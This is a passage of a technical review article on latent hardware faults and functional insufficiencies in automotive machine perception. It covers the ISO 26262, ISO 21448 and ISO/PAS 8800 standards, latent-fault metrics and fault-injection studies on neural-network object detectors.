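# Latent faults and undetected errors in safety-critical machine perception

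## How a perception error becomes a dangerous action

Machine perception converts sensor data into a description of the surroundings that another system can act on, including which objects are present, where they are and how they are moving. Automated cars, driverless trains, industrial robots and programs that mark suspicious regions in medical scans all rely on it. It is safety-critical when a wrong description can lead to injury. Most standards on the subject cover road vehicles, so engineers' terms for perception errors come largely from the car industry.

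All machine perception systems make errors, and an error becomes dangerous when nothing compensates for it. A car's object detector produces new results many times a second, and some of them are wrong, but the car usually drives on safely because a later image, another sensor or the driver compensates for the mistake.

### From the camera to the brakes

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and another vehicle has stopped in its lane. The car has a camera, a radar, which measures distance and speed with radio waves, and a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) sets out the processing steps for a car that looks for stop signs with a camera, and much the same steps apply to a stopped vehicle.

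The first stages of perception process each camera image, or frame, separately. Software evens out the light level, removes noise and resizes the frame. It can also reject a frame that is too dark, too noisy or from a damaged sensor, and a rejection can put the car into a safe state. An object detector, typically a neural network, then draws a rectangle (a bounding box) around each object it finds, and a classifier labels the contents of each box, for example as "car" or "pedestrian".

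The tracker supplies the memory by keeping a list of objects. It matches new boxes to objects already on the list and estimates where each object is and where it is heading. Fusion adds radar and lidar data about the same objects. In the design that Hawkins describes, one "object database" handles both tracking and fusion. The list has a finite capacity, so the software has to merge some entries and discard others, and it can also lose a real vehicle this way. The planner uses the list to choose an action, then sends commands to the brakes and steering. The list is its only source of information about the road. If the stopped vehicle is not on the list, the planner holds the car's speed and the car drives into the obstacle, even though the planner and brakes both work as designed.

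Engineers call a missed object a false negative. A false positive is an object on the list that does not exist or is really something else, and it is often no safer than a missed object. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) gives the example of an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign on a highway for a vehicle ahead and brakes. Hawkins points out that a car that stops for no reason risks being hit from behind and can provoke other drivers into overtaking suddenly. The list can also give a real object the wrong position, which may place a stopped vehicle outside the car's path when it is actually in it, or a parked vehicle in the path when it is actually outside it.

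How many errors a car can tolerate depends on how far it can travel before it must brake. A car that brakes at 5 metres per second squared from 20 metres per second needs v²/2a = 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. If detection begins at 80 metres and runs at a round ten frames a second, the car has 40 metres, or twenty frames over two seconds, before it must start to brake. It can miss an object in one of those frames and still stop in time. Hawkins uses the same reasoning for stop signs to require that the network correctly detect a sign in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres.

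The example requirement is stricter for false positives. Where there is no stop sign, the network must report none with a probability above 99% per frame. At ten frames a second, the remaining 1% would still allow one phantom sign every ten seconds on average. A car that braked for every single-frame detection would be undriveable, so the planner has to wait for further frames to confirm a detection. Each frame of waiting brings the car two metres closer to any real obstacle, which leaves less distance to recover from a missed detection.

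### Faults, errors and failures

Safety engineers distinguish between "fault", "error" and "failure", which everyday speech uses almost interchangeably. Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions*, a software company's guide to the vocabulary of the main car safety standard, defines all three. A fault is an abnormal condition that can cause an element (any part of the system, from a chip to a whole sensor) to fail. An error is a discrepancy between a computed, observed or measured value and the true or correct one. A failure is the loss or reduction of an element's ability to perform a function as required.

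In the running example, the fault might be a memory cell in the radar's processor that sticks at one value. The radar then calculates a wrong bearing for the stopped vehicle, which is an error. Once it places the vehicle outside the lane, it has failed to report an obstacle ahead, which is a failure. These terms depend on the level of analysis. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10* (2018) states that a failure of a component is a fault of the "item", the complete vehicle function under study, so an engineer responsible for the radar can correctly call an event a failure while an engineer responsible for automatic braking correctly calls it a fault. ISO also separates random hardware faults from systematic faults, which originate in design or specification. Software faults are always systematic, so every car with the same program has them.

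According to Ansys, an error can come from either a fault or unforeseen operating conditions, so a wrong output from a perception system does not prove that anything has broken. Under these definitions, a failure is a loss of the function "as required", which is a stronger test than "as specified". A detector can fully meet its written specification and still fail if the specification was wrong.

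The standard remedy for faults is a safety mechanism, a function that detects or controls them so that the system stays safe. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* (2018) gives a simple example in which a system compares two temperature sensors, treats a difference of 5 °C or more as a fault, and switches to a safe state. If the comparison stopped working, the temperatures would still look normal and nobody would know that the protection was gone. A hidden fault like this is called a latent fault, and Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions* describes such faults as harmless by themselves.

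### When nothing has broken

The detector may miss the stopped vehicle even if none of its parts is defective. Its training images may have included few vehicles of that shape, or the camera may be unable to distinguish a grey trailer from a grey road. ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF), covers such cases.

In ISO 21448, the causal chain begins with a functional insufficiency, which takes one of two forms. An insufficiency of specification is a gap in the designers' requirements, such as the omission of an uncommon road sign. A performance insufficiency is a limit of technical capability, such as a sensor's range. The manufacturer may be unaware of either. The insufficiency has no effect until a triggering condition, which is a specific condition of the driving scenario, activates it. Several conditions can also build up gradually and activate it together. The affected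 element then produces an inadequate output, which ISO calls an output insufficiency. Alone or combined with output insufficiencies of other elements, this contributes to hazardous behaviour, meaning behaviour of the whole vehicle that can lead to harm.

Suppose the stopped vehicle is a flat trailer with the sun low behind it. The low sun is the triggering condition, the detector's weakness at low contrast is the functional insufficiency, and the missing bounding box is the output insufficiency. If the radar reports the trailer, the object list is still correct and the car brakes. But suppose the radar's software discards echoes from stationary objects so that the car does not brake for bridges and signs. Then neither sensor reports the trailer and the car holds its speed, which is hazardous behaviour. ISO uses the term "multiple-point functional insufficiency" for a weakness that is dangerous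 only in combination with weaknesses in other elements.

For harm to occur, the scenario must also contain something to hit, and the people involved must fail to regain control. ISO illustrates this with a Level 2 driving assistant, which steers and controls speed while the driver remains responsible for watching the road. One triggering condition sends the car along a wrong path, a second prevents the driver-monitoring camera from detecting inattention, and the driver happens to be inattentive. If any of the three were absent, no one in the example would be harmed.

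A perception system can produce many wrong outputs without causing a dangerous action. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car that must stop at a road sign of a kind absent from its neural network's training data. If the network fails to recognise the sign, the car may drive through. If the network mistakes it for a different sign that also requires stopping, the car stops despite the error. An engineer who looked only at the car's behaviour would count the second case as a success and learn nothing about the gap in the training data.

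Abrecht and colleagues also warn against working backwards from the output alone, because different triggering conditions can lead to the same wrong output and call for different remedies. A network may miss a stop sign because the design is unfamiliar, or because someone has put a sticker on it with a pattern that disrupts the network's calculation. More varied training images would help with the unfamiliar design but might do little against the sticker.

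*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) connects this chain with the older one of fault, error and failure. In Burton's model, the faults are insufficiencies in a trained network, which cause errors on certain inputs. An error becomes a safety-related failure only if later processing does not compensate for it. That processing might suppress outputs for unfamiliar inputs, repeat a calculation by another method, or check whether a result is plausible. Compensation makes the system safer but also hides the underlying weakness.

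### What the three standards cover

Three ISO documents divide this territory between them.

| Document | Subject | Example from the approach to the stopped vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262:2018 | Electrical and electronic systems that malfunction | A stuck memory cell shifts the radar's bearing |
| ISO 21448:2022 | Systems that work as built, but not well enough | The detector misses a trailer in low sun |
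| ISO/PAS 8800:2024 | Both problems, where the element uses AI | Gaps in the detector's training data, or a hardware fault that corrupts its calculations |

The distinction between faults and functional insufficiencies is partly a convention. ISO acknowledges that functional insufficiencies could count as systematic faults, but treats them separately because the measures against them differ. ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe and deals with departures from it, explicitly excluding "nominal performance". A workshop can't fix a detector that is weak in low sun by replacing it, as it could a broken radar, because the replacement would have the same weakness, as would the detector in every other car of that model. ISO 21448, which covers functional insufficiencies, also covers foreseeable misuse by the driver, but leaves cybersecurity threats to a separate standard.

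ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends both standards to AI. It applies where AI performs the function, as in an object detector, and where AI serves as a safety mechanism, as when a second network checks the first. Manufacturers must build an assurance argument for each project, which is a reasoned case, with evidence, that the AI elements are safe enough. The document sets no pass mark because, according to ISO, AI has too many applications and changes too quickly for detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk.

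A fourth document, ISO's technical specification 5083, *Road vehicles* (2025), gives guidance on demonstrating the safety of whole automated driving systems at Levels 3 and 4, where the system rather than the driver monitors the road. ISO published it in April 2025 and registered a revision that December.

All three main documents were still current at the start of December 2026, and ISO was revising each of them. The new edition of ISO 26262 is the furthest along. A twelve-week ballot on the draft of *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8*, which covers supporting processes, opened on 14 October 2026 and runs into January 2027. The second edition of ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, is at an early stage. ISO began studying a working draft in July 2026, and the wording of its scope is unchanged from 2022.

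The AI document is likely to change the most. ISO marked it for revision in February 2026, and in October registered two parts of a new series of full international standards: *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, on definitions and concepts, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, on general requirements. Work on two supplements began in June, *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* and *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*. The 2024 document uses the phrase "output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors", whereas the scope of the new series refers only to "AI errors". This may just be simpler wording, or it could mean that the distinction between a broken element and an inadequate one will matter less when the element is a neural network.

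### Why the rate of errors is not enough

The usual measure of a perception system is how often it is wrong. Burton writes the measured failure rate as

λ = (inputs within the system's scope on which it breaks its guarantee) / (all inputs within its scope),

and the system passes if 1 − λ exceeds an agreed threshold. Consider what this leaves out. Twenty approaches to a stopped vehicle, with forty frames in each, make 800 frames, and a detector that is right 95% of the time misses forty of them. It might miss two in every approach, well apart, and the car would brake in good time on all twenty occasions. Or it might miss all forty in a single approach, and if no other sensor reported the vehicle, the car would hit it without braking. In both cases λ is 0.05. Burton accordingly lists a maximum number of successive errors as a separate kind of requirement, and *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), a refinement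 of the ISO 21448 model, adds "hazardous error sequences" to it on the ground that single errors are often safe.

Errors can combine in ways other than over time. The camera and the radar can be wrong in the same second for separate reasons, or a weakness can sit in a car for months before some condition exposes it. Someone inspecting any one of these errors alone might well have judged it tolerable. How can errors that are harmless individually, or seem so, produce an accident together?

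## Hardware faults that stay hidden

The clearest case of harmless errors adding up is a pair of hardware faults, the first of which nobody notices. Chip designers commonly use an error-correcting code (ECC) to protect memory such as the radar memory that stores the stopped vehicle's bearing. An encoder adds check bits to every word written to the memory, and a decoder uses them to find wrong bits each time the word is read. The usual version corrects one wrong bit per word and detects two.

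If a memory cell in the radar sticks, the error-correcting decoder corrects the stored bearing and the car still brakes for the vehicle ahead. The car also brakes if only the decoder fails and passes every word unchecked, because the memory is still sound. If both fail, the radar can place the vehicle ahead outside the lane, and the car may not brake. The two faults may occur years apart, and the car drives normally in between.

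### Which faults count as latent

Microchip, following ISO 26262, defines a latent fault as a multiple-point fault that no safety mechanism detects and no driver perceives within the "multiple-point fault detection interval". Ansys defines a multiple-point fault as an individual fault that violates a safety goal only in combination with other independent faults. A safety goal is a top-level requirement, for example that a malfunction must not cause the car to overlook an obstacle.

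| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Does not significantly raise the chance of violating a safety goal | A stuck cell that the program never reads |
| Single-point | Violates a safety goal directly, with no safety mechanism covering the element | A stuck cell in a memory without ECC |
| Residual | Violates a safety goal directly, because it escapes the mechanism that covers the element | Damage to three bits of one word, which the decoder can mistake for a correctable error |
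| Detected | Harmless alone, and a safety mechanism finds it in time | A stuck cell that the ECC corrects and reports |
| Perceived | Harmless alone, and the driver notices it in time | A decoder fault that sets off false alarms, so that the driving assistant keeps switching off |
| Latent | Harmless alone, and neither a mechanism nor the driver notices it in time | A decoder that passes every word as correct |

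A fault's class depends on what surrounds it. If the ECC corrects a stuck cell but reports nothing, the fault is latent, because one more wrong bit in the same word will exceed what the decoder can correct. In *ISO 26262 Fault Analysis in Safety Mechanisms*, Grosse, Hampton and colleagues (2019) calculated how much reporting improves fault detection in the ECC decoder of a general-purpose microcontroller. They separated the decoder's "active" circuitry, where faults can reach the data, from its "passive" circuitry, where faults can reach only the alarm signals (New Electronics, *Hardware progress*). With an alarm for double errors alone, the design detected 15.7% of multiple-point faults in the active part and 40% in the passive part. Adding an alarm for corrected single errors raised those shares to 47.7% and 89.5%.

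The decoder needs checking too. A start-up test can feed it words with deliberate errors to confirm that the alarm goes off. The test could also break, but harm would then require faults in the test, the decoder and the memory, and ISO 26262 classes combinations of three or more faults as safe. Atsushi Sakurai's *Generalized Formula for the Calculation of a Probabilistic Metric* (In Compliance, 2017) therefore assumes in its calculations that such tests never fail. This convention avoids an endless chain of checks, but it relies on the three faults being independent.

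How quickly must a check find a fault? Where the fault alone could cause harm, detection and reaction together have to fit into the time before the hazardous event, which Gravagnone (2025), in *Functional Safety Analysis and Embedded Safety Mechanisms Implementation*, writes as

fault tolerant time > detection time + reaction time.

For the car approaching the stopped vehicle, this is seconds at most, so the ECC has to work on every read. A broken decoder is less urgent because it does harm only if a second fault follows. The chipmaker Infineon says that the interval between the two faults that a design must allow for is normally 12 to 24 hours in the most restrictive case. Tests for latent faults can therefore run less often. Gravagnone says that fast self-tests usually run during operation to catch faults that are immediately dangerous, while slower, more thorough ones run at start-up to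 catch latent faults.

### The latent fault metric

ISO 26262 limits latent faults with a ratio. Each hardware element has a failure rate λ, which engineers usually express in FIT (failures in time), where 1 FIT is one failure per billion hours. The latent fault metric (LFM) is

LFM = 1 − Σλ(latent multiple-point) / Σ(λ − λ(single-point) − λ(residual)),

with both sums running over all safety-related hardware elements. The denominator is what remains after removing the faults that are dangerous on their own, so it contains the safe faults and all the multiple-point faults. Single-point and residual faults have a metric of their own, the single-point fault metric, which is one minus their share of the total failure rate.

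The targets depend on the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), a grade from A to D based on how severe the possible harm is, how often the car is in a situation where it could occur, and how easily people could avert it. Gravagnone lists a minimum LFM of 60% for ASIL B, 80% for C and 90% for D, and a minimum single-point fault metric of 90%, 97% and 99% for the same levels. Both metrics cover only random hardware faults. They exclude weaknesses in a design that works exactly as built, because those have no failure rate to include in the calculation.

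Some secondary accounts get the denominator of the latent-fault metric wrong. The engineering blog Systems Synapse, for example, subtracts the safe faults from the total rate, whereas ISO 26262 subtracts the single-point and residual faults. Suppose a chip has a total rate of 1,000 FIT, of which 10 are single-point or residual, 600 safe, 340 detected or perceived and 50 latent. The ISO formula gives 1 − 50/990 = 94.9%, which is enough for ASIL D. The blog's version gives 1 − 50/400 = 87.5%, which is too low. Under the ISO formula, adding circuitry whose faults are harmless improves the score even though it removes no latent faults.

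Adding well-protected circuitry has a similar effect. Grosse and colleagues analysed a memory buffer that holds a queue of 32-bit words, each protected by seven ECC check bits. Nothing protects the control logic that decides which word to write or read next. They then enlarged the buffer from 16 entries to 1,024.

| | 16 entries | 1,024 entries |
|---|---|---|
| Possible faults in the protected memory | 9,752 | 613,054 |
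| Possible faults in the unprotected control logic | 658 | 17,466 |
| Single-point fault metric | 90.60% | 97.17% |
| Latent fault metric | 76.62% | 87.45% |

On these figures, the larger buffer meets the ASIL C targets on both metrics, while the smaller one meets only the ASIL B targets, although it has no added protection. Its control logic has more than 26 times as many possible faults, each of which could send the wrong word to the rest of the system. Grosse and colleagues assume that diagnostics find 90% of the multiple-point faults in the memory, which leaves about 970 latent faults in the small buffer and about 61,000 in the large one.

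Their fault counts, entered in the ISO formula with every fault equally likely, give latent-fault scores of about 84% and 90%, which are different from the percentages they report. They seem to have counted single-point and residual faults against the latent metric as well. The score rises with the size of the memory with either calculation.

Gravagnone points out that dividing one failure rate by another cancels out time, so neither ratio shows how often anything dangerous will happen. ISO 26262 partly remedies this by adding an absolute figure, the probabilistic metric for random hardware failures (PMHF), which is the average rate at which such failures violate a safety goal over the vehicle's life. The target is below 100 FIT for ASIL B and C and below 10 FIT for ASIL D. A larger buffer with more unprotected control logic would have a higher PMHF.

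### How often to check

A latent fault adds to the absolute figure in proportion to the time it stays hidden. Suppose a backup fails unnoticed at a rate of λ = 1 in a million hours, and engineers test it every T hours and repair it immediately. A fault is equally likely to arrive at any point between two tests, so on average it remains hidden for T/2 hours. About λT of the intervals contain a fault. The backup is therefore unavailable for a fraction

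λT × (T/2) / T = λT/2

of the time. If the test takes place once in 10,000 hours, which is about the working life of a car, this comes to 0.5%. With a test every hour it is 0.00005%.

Now let the main function also fail at 1 in a million hours. The rate at which it fails while the backup is already broken is 10⁻⁶ × 0.005 = 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, or 5 FIT, half of the whole ASIL D allowance. Hourly testing cuts it 10,000-fold, to 0.0005 FIT. Infineon gives the same reasoning as a formula for the PMHF,

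PMHF = λ(single-point) + λ(residual) + ½ × λ(mechanism, latent) × λ(function) × lifetime,

in which the last term describes a safety mechanism that breaks unnoticed and that nobody checks for the life of the car. The term assumes that the safety mechanism breaks first. Sakurai observes that in a redundant system the main function can also be the one that breaks first and stays hidden, because the backup takes over without anyone noticing. For two identical, unmonitored channels, counting both orders doubles the result.

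The 10,000-fold gain depends on a test that finds every fault. *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics* (Nabarun Das and William Taylor, In Compliance, 2016) divides the backup's faults into those the test can find, which stay hidden only until the next test, and those it cannot, which stay hidden for the life of the car. If the hourly test in the example finds 90% of faults, the backup is unavailable for 0.1 × 0.5% + 0.9 × 0.00005%, or about 0.05% of the time. That is only a tenfold improvement. Testing every minute would add almost nothing, so to improve further the engineers would have to make the test more thorough.

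Das and Taylor also give a reason not to exaggerate the problem. They analyse an electric power-steering system in which a current check is meant to catch a faulty motor driver and cut its power through a relay. The driver fails at 28 FIT, the check covers 90% of its faults, and the car tests the relay at every start, on average once an hour. In their calculation, 99.98% of the probability of failure comes from driver faults that the check misses, and 0.02% from double faults, such as a driver fault combined with a broken relay. The double-fault share is so small because it comes from multiplying two small probabilities, which is valid only if the faults are independent. Das and Taylor warn that analysts tend to assume independence where an objective look would find a correlation.

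Other industries had to deal with hidden faults before carmakers did. IEC 61508, the general industrial standard from which ISO 26262 derives, relies on proof tests, which are periodic inspections for dangerous failures that automatic diagnostics have missed. These tests are especially important for protective functions that a plant needs at most once a year, such as an emergency shutdown valve, because a broken valve could go unnoticed until the emergency. The standard grades these functions by their average probability of failing when needed, which for a single channel is again λT/2. With the failure rate used above, a proof test every 10,000 hours gives 0.005, which meets safety integrity level 2, and a test every 1,000 hours gives 0.0005, which meets level 3. Infineon notes that IEC 61508 has no equivalent of the latent fault metric. Maintenance staff can carry out proof tests in a factory,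 but a car mostly has to test itself.

Aviation authorities set limits on specific combinations of failures. The American and European rules for large aeroplanes (section 25.1309 of each code) require designers to eliminate significant latent failures where practical and otherwise to minimise how long they stay hidden. Stricter conditions apply where two failures are enough for a catastrophe and one of them could stay latent for more than one flight. The manufacturer must show that adding redundancy is impractical. It must also show that, once the latent failure is present, a catastrophe from any further single failure is still "remote" (roughly, no more than 1 in 100,000 flight hours). Finally, the probabilities of the latent failures that could combine with any one evident failure must add up to no more than 1 in 1,000. If that probability is the failure rate times the longest gap between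 checks, a part that fails once in a million hours needs a check at least every 1,000 hours. Because the rule applies to each dangerous combination separately, a large, well-protected memory elsewhere in the aircraft cannot make up for a combination that exceeds the limits.

### Flipping bits in object detectors

These calculations assume that engineers know which faults are dangerous. This is hard to know for a neural network with millions of parameters, so researchers inject faults and observe the output. A typical fault is a bit flip, which can happen when a cosmic-ray neutron strikes a memory chip. A flip in an activation (an intermediate result) lasts for one frame, because the network calculates new activations for the next, but a flip in a weight (a number fixed by training) remains until the system reloads or corrects it.

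The effect of a bit flip depends heavily on which bit changes. Most of these experiments use 32-bit floating-point numbers, which have one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent that sets the scale, and 23 for the digits. In a weight of 0.01, flipping the last digit bit changes the value by less than one part in eight million. Flipping the top exponent bit multiplies it by 2¹²⁸, to about 3 × 10³⁶. Occasionally the network's arithmetic then produces an infinite or undefined number, which software can easily detect. If the output changes without any such warning, engineers call it silent data corruption.

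In *Hardware faults that matter*, Qutub, Geissler and colleagues (2022) made 50,000 random single-bit flips in the activations and weights of three object detectors, YOLOv3, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN, using street scenes and everyday photographs. They counted an image as silently corrupted if the number of false or missed objects differed from the fault-free result. This happened in 0.4% to 1.8% of images with a flipped activation bit and in 1.5% to 4.2% of those with a flipped weight bit. The top exponent bit caused almost all the damage from weight flips. It is one bit in 32, or about 3%, so rates of this size are unsurprising.

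When a fault corrupted the detections for an image, they were often badly wrong, in ways that differed between detectors. After a corrupting activation flip, YOLOv3 reported an average of 333 additional false objects on everyday photographs. Faster R-CNN added no false objects, but on one set of street scenes it lost a third of the objects it had correctly found, while its average confidence barely changed, from 0.89 to 0.90. Missing objects would be much harder to notice than hundreds of false ones, because a short, high-confidence list that omits a pedestrian can still look plausible.

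Qutub and colleagues also found that average precision, the usual accuracy score for detectors, measures this kind of damage poorly because it pools objects from all images. YOLOv3's score fell from 89.4% to 34.4% although only about 3% of images were corrupted, because those images contained so many false detections with high confidence scores. Faster R-CNN's score changed by less than 0.1%, although 0.7% of images had lost more than 30% of their correct detections.

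A tracker would normally filter out a single bad frame, so the study then tested permanent faults, with bits stuck at 1 throughout a 126-frame driving sequence. An object counted as persistent if it appeared in at least 10 frames out of 15, a window of about half a second. Persistent ghosts resulted from 3% of faults in weights and 1.8% of faults in activations. When the stuck bit was the top exponent bit of a weight, the chance was 96%, and the ghosts covered more than 81% of the image on average. Persistent misses were much rarer. These results come from one detector and one short drive, but they show that a tracker offers little protection against a fault that repeats in every frame.

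### Checking the range of activations

The worst bit flips produce very large numbers, so a simple check can catch most of them. Engineers run the fault-free network on training images, record the highest and lowest activation in each layer, and use these as limits during operation. *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (2020) introduced a version called Ranger, which first limits the activation functions because they recur throughout a network. It then limits selected layers between them, where a wrong value could grow again before reaching the next limit.

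Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured how reliably such limits reveal a fault. They worked with three image classifiers and injected 500 weight faults, each lasting for 1,000 images, and 100,000 activation faults, each lasting for one image. In ResNet-50, 1.8% of weight faults and 1.3% of activation faults silently changed the classification. The classification was silently wrong 98.1% of the time when a weight fault pushed an activation over its limit, and about 5 times in 100,000 when all activations stayed within their limits. For weight faults, the check had a precision and a recall above 0.99, so nearly every alarm was justified and it missed almost no errors. For activation faults, it also missed very few errors but raised more false alarms, particularly in the two older networks, VGG-16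 and AlexNet.

When a range check finds an excessive value, the software must replace it. Ranger reduces the value to the limit, while another method sets it to zero because missing information is assumed to be less harmful than corrupted information. Geissler and colleagues also tried rescaling the excessive values to preserve the differences between them. In a test on traffic-camera images of vehicles, range checks reduced dangerous and harmless confusions by about the same proportion.

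This result may not fully carry over to cars. The classifiers had to name one object per image. Qutub and colleagues found that a detector can also miss objects after flips in lower exponent bits, which produce less extreme values. The number format also matters, because many accelerators, the chips that run neural networks, use 8-bit integers. A flip in an 8-bit integer moves the value by at most half the available range, so the error may well stay inside the limits. The range check is itself a safety mechanism, and it can have latent faults in the memory that stores its limits or in the comparison.

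### From a flipped bit to a collision

Experiments on complete driving systems are more reassuring, at least when the faults are random. *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) reports 5,000 random injections, made over several weeks in simulation, into driving software from NVIDIA and Baidu. Of the single-bit injections, 1.93% silently corrupted a command to the throttle, brakes or steering, and the software recovered every time without a safety violation. Another 7.35% made the system crash or hang, which a backup computer could detect. The software recalculated its picture of the road 60 to 100 times a second, so a brief error had little time to affect the vehicle. Filters also smoothed out sudden changes, and in most scenes there was nothing nearby to hit.

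Jha and colleagues then searched 98,400 possible faults for the exceptions, those that would turn a positive safety margin negative. The margin was the distance the car could travel without a collision minus the distance it needed to stop. A statistical model of how errors spread through the software picked out 561 faults in less than four hours, whereas simulating all 98,400 would have taken 615 days. When the 561 were simulated, 460 caused a hazard. These were concentrated in 68 of 7,200 scenes. In one example, another vehicle had just cut in, reducing the margin from 20 metres to 2, when the injected fault raised the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6.

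The two results measure different things. The selected faults set whole outputs of software modules to their minimum or maximum, a much cruder disturbance than one flipped bit, and a search for the worst cases cannot show how common they are. The selected faults do show that the same fault can be harmless for weeks and dangerous in the second after another driver cuts in, so a few weeks of random testing could easily miss the danger.

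In *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied a similar search to individual weights. They connected OpenPilot, an open-source driving assistant, to a driving simulator and flipped two bits in its neural network, leaving them flipped for the rest of the run. Randomly placed flips led to an unsafe following distance in 0.5% of runs and a lane departure in 1%, compared with 0% and 1% without a fault. When they chose bits for their effect on the planned path but flipped them at random moments, the figures rose to 31% and 68%. When they also waited for a dangerous moment, such as a short gap to the car ahead, the figures rose to 42.25% and 76%, and 61% of runs ended in a side collision. The choice of bits therefore mattered far more than the timing. The attack also worked on a later OpenPilot version with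 a redesigned network and 16-bit numbers, where half the runs led to a lane departure.

The comparison probably overstates the difference between random faults and those found by the search. Zhao and colleagues flipped only sign bits in the random comparison, while the search could also choose exponent bits, which do the most damage. They chose double flips because ordinary ECC cannot correct two wrong bits in one word. ECC can still detect them, so these faults would not stay hidden in a car that has working ECC and responds properly to its alarm. They would still be dangerous if the decoder were broken or the alarm were ignored.

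### Testing the chip instead of the program

Nearly all these injections simplify hardware faults by changing numbers in software. *RTL Fault Injection of a Deployed Graph Neural Network Trigger* (2026), a study of an accelerator for the Belle II particle-physics experiment, cites a review of 139 papers which found that software-level injection cannot reproduce certain failures in the flow of execution. For instance, a fault in the logic that sequences an accelerator's work may not resemble a single wrong weight.

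Recent studies inject faults closer to the hardware. *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* (2025) forces errors into the registers of a simulated 8-bit accelerator. Testing a real chip in a particle beam would be more realistic, but engineers could observe few of its internal signals. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026) disturbs a commercial accelerator with electromagnetic pulses. It cautions that fault rates from prototypes on reprogrammable chips do not carry over directly to finished chips. *FaultGene* (2026) describes a test bench that runs driving software on physical hardware and can flip bits in processor registers, delay sensor data or shift a sensor's assumed position.

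Even these methods do not fully assess the danger of latent faults. The Belle II study criticises earlier accelerator experiments for injecting one fault per run, because faults in real operation accumulate. Injecting a single fault into a sound machine measures how dangerous that fault is on its own, whereas a latent fault, by definition, does its harm when a second fault occurs.

Testing pairs of faults is much harder because there are so many. *Large-Scale Application of Fault Injection into PyTorch Models* (2023) points out that a network with 10 million 16-bit parameters has 160 million bits that could flip, already too many to test one by one on a realistic set of images. Those bits form about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ possible pairs, not counting faults in the ECC, the range checks or the accelerator's control logic.

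## Hidden weaknesses in a system that is not broken

When a camera and a radar both miss a flat trailer in low sun, neither has a latent fault, because no element is in an abnormal condition. But their weaknesses resemble a stuck memory cell behind a broken error-correcting decoder. Each does little harm while another element compensates for it, and the driver gets no sign when that protection is missing.

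### What ISO 21448 defines

ISO (2022) calls a functional insufficiency single-point if it leads directly to hazardous behaviour when one or more triggering conditions activate it. A multiple-point functional insufficiency does so only in combination with functional insufficiencies of other elements. Both definitions also cover insufficiencies that leave the system unable to prevent, or to detect and mitigate, foreseeable misuse by the driver.

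Whether a weakness is single-point or multiple-point depends on the system's architecture. A camera's weakness at low contrast is single-point in a car that has only a camera and multiple-point in a car that also has radar. The multiple-point label can make a design look safer than it is. If the radar discards every stationary echo, the camera's weakness is still classified as multiple-point, even though the radar never helps detect a stopped vehicle.

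In ISO's example of a Level 2 highway assistant, harm requires two weaknesses and an inattentive driver. Read literally, the definitions make both weaknesses single-point rather than multiple-point, because the one in the sensing element leads directly to hazardous behaviour and the one in the driver-monitoring camera leads directly to an inability to detect misuse. The sensing weakness remains single-point even if the driver prevents the harm by correcting the steering every time.

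A latent fault is harmless on its own and goes unnoticed. ISO 21448 has a counterpart to the first condition, but its vocabulary has no term for an insufficiency that goes unnoticed and sets no time limit for noticing one. The standard does allow for detection while driving. It defines "fallback" as the response that takes over the driving task or brings the car to a minimal risk condition. This includes responses to a detected functional insufficiency, and one of the definition's examples is a sensor blocked by ice.

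ISO 21448 does not define "latent insufficiency", which is an analogy with the hardware term "latent fault". It can usefully mean a functional insufficiency whose presence or effect stays unnoticed because nothing has activated it or because something else compensates for it. This meaning is broader than the hardware term because it includes single-point insufficiencies, which can go unnoticed for years and then cause hazardous behaviour on their own the first time their trigger occurs.

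### Three ways to stay hidden

The simplest reason a weakness stays hidden is that nothing has triggered it yet. In *Safety-Related Systems in Road Vehicles with Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the testing company UL gives the example of a training dataset whose specification omits a class of animal, so the network never learns to recognise it. The gap has no effect until one of these animals is on the road, when the network may miss it or mislabel it.

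A weakness can also stay hidden after its trigger has occurred, because another element compensates. For example, if the camera loses the trailer in the sun but a radar that reports stationary objects keeps it on the object list, the car brakes normally. Abrecht and colleagues recommend sensor fusion as a remedy for networks that can be misled by small changes to the input, and for predictions that flicker from frame to frame. But if the software stores only the merged object list, engineers who examine the drive later will find no trace of the camera's miss.

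Finally, the monitor that should report the problem may itself be inadequate. One such monitor is the driver-monitoring camera in ISO's example. Another is software that checks whether a car is within its operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a function is designed to work. If this software misclassifies an ordinary road as a motorway, the car can switch on a function outside that domain, and the check will report no problem.

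Finding each of these weaknesses requires different evidence. Driving in more varied conditions can trigger a dormant fault. To find an object that one sensor missed and another detected, engineers have to compare the sensors' separate outputs before fusion merges them. A faulty monitor is harder to expose because its own reports are the usual evidence, so engineers have to check those reports against an independent reference, such as hand-labelled recordings.

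### Undetected, unhandled and mishandled outputs

Once a trigger has activated a weakness, the danger depends on how the rest of the car handles the bad output. Three informal terms describe how this can go wrong. The cases are hypothetical, and in each the car is approaching the trailer with the sun low behind it.

| Output insufficiency | Meaning | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Undetected | No monitor, other element or driver recognises in time that the output is inadequate | The detector reports an empty lane with high confidence, the radar discards the trailer's echo, and no alarm sounds |
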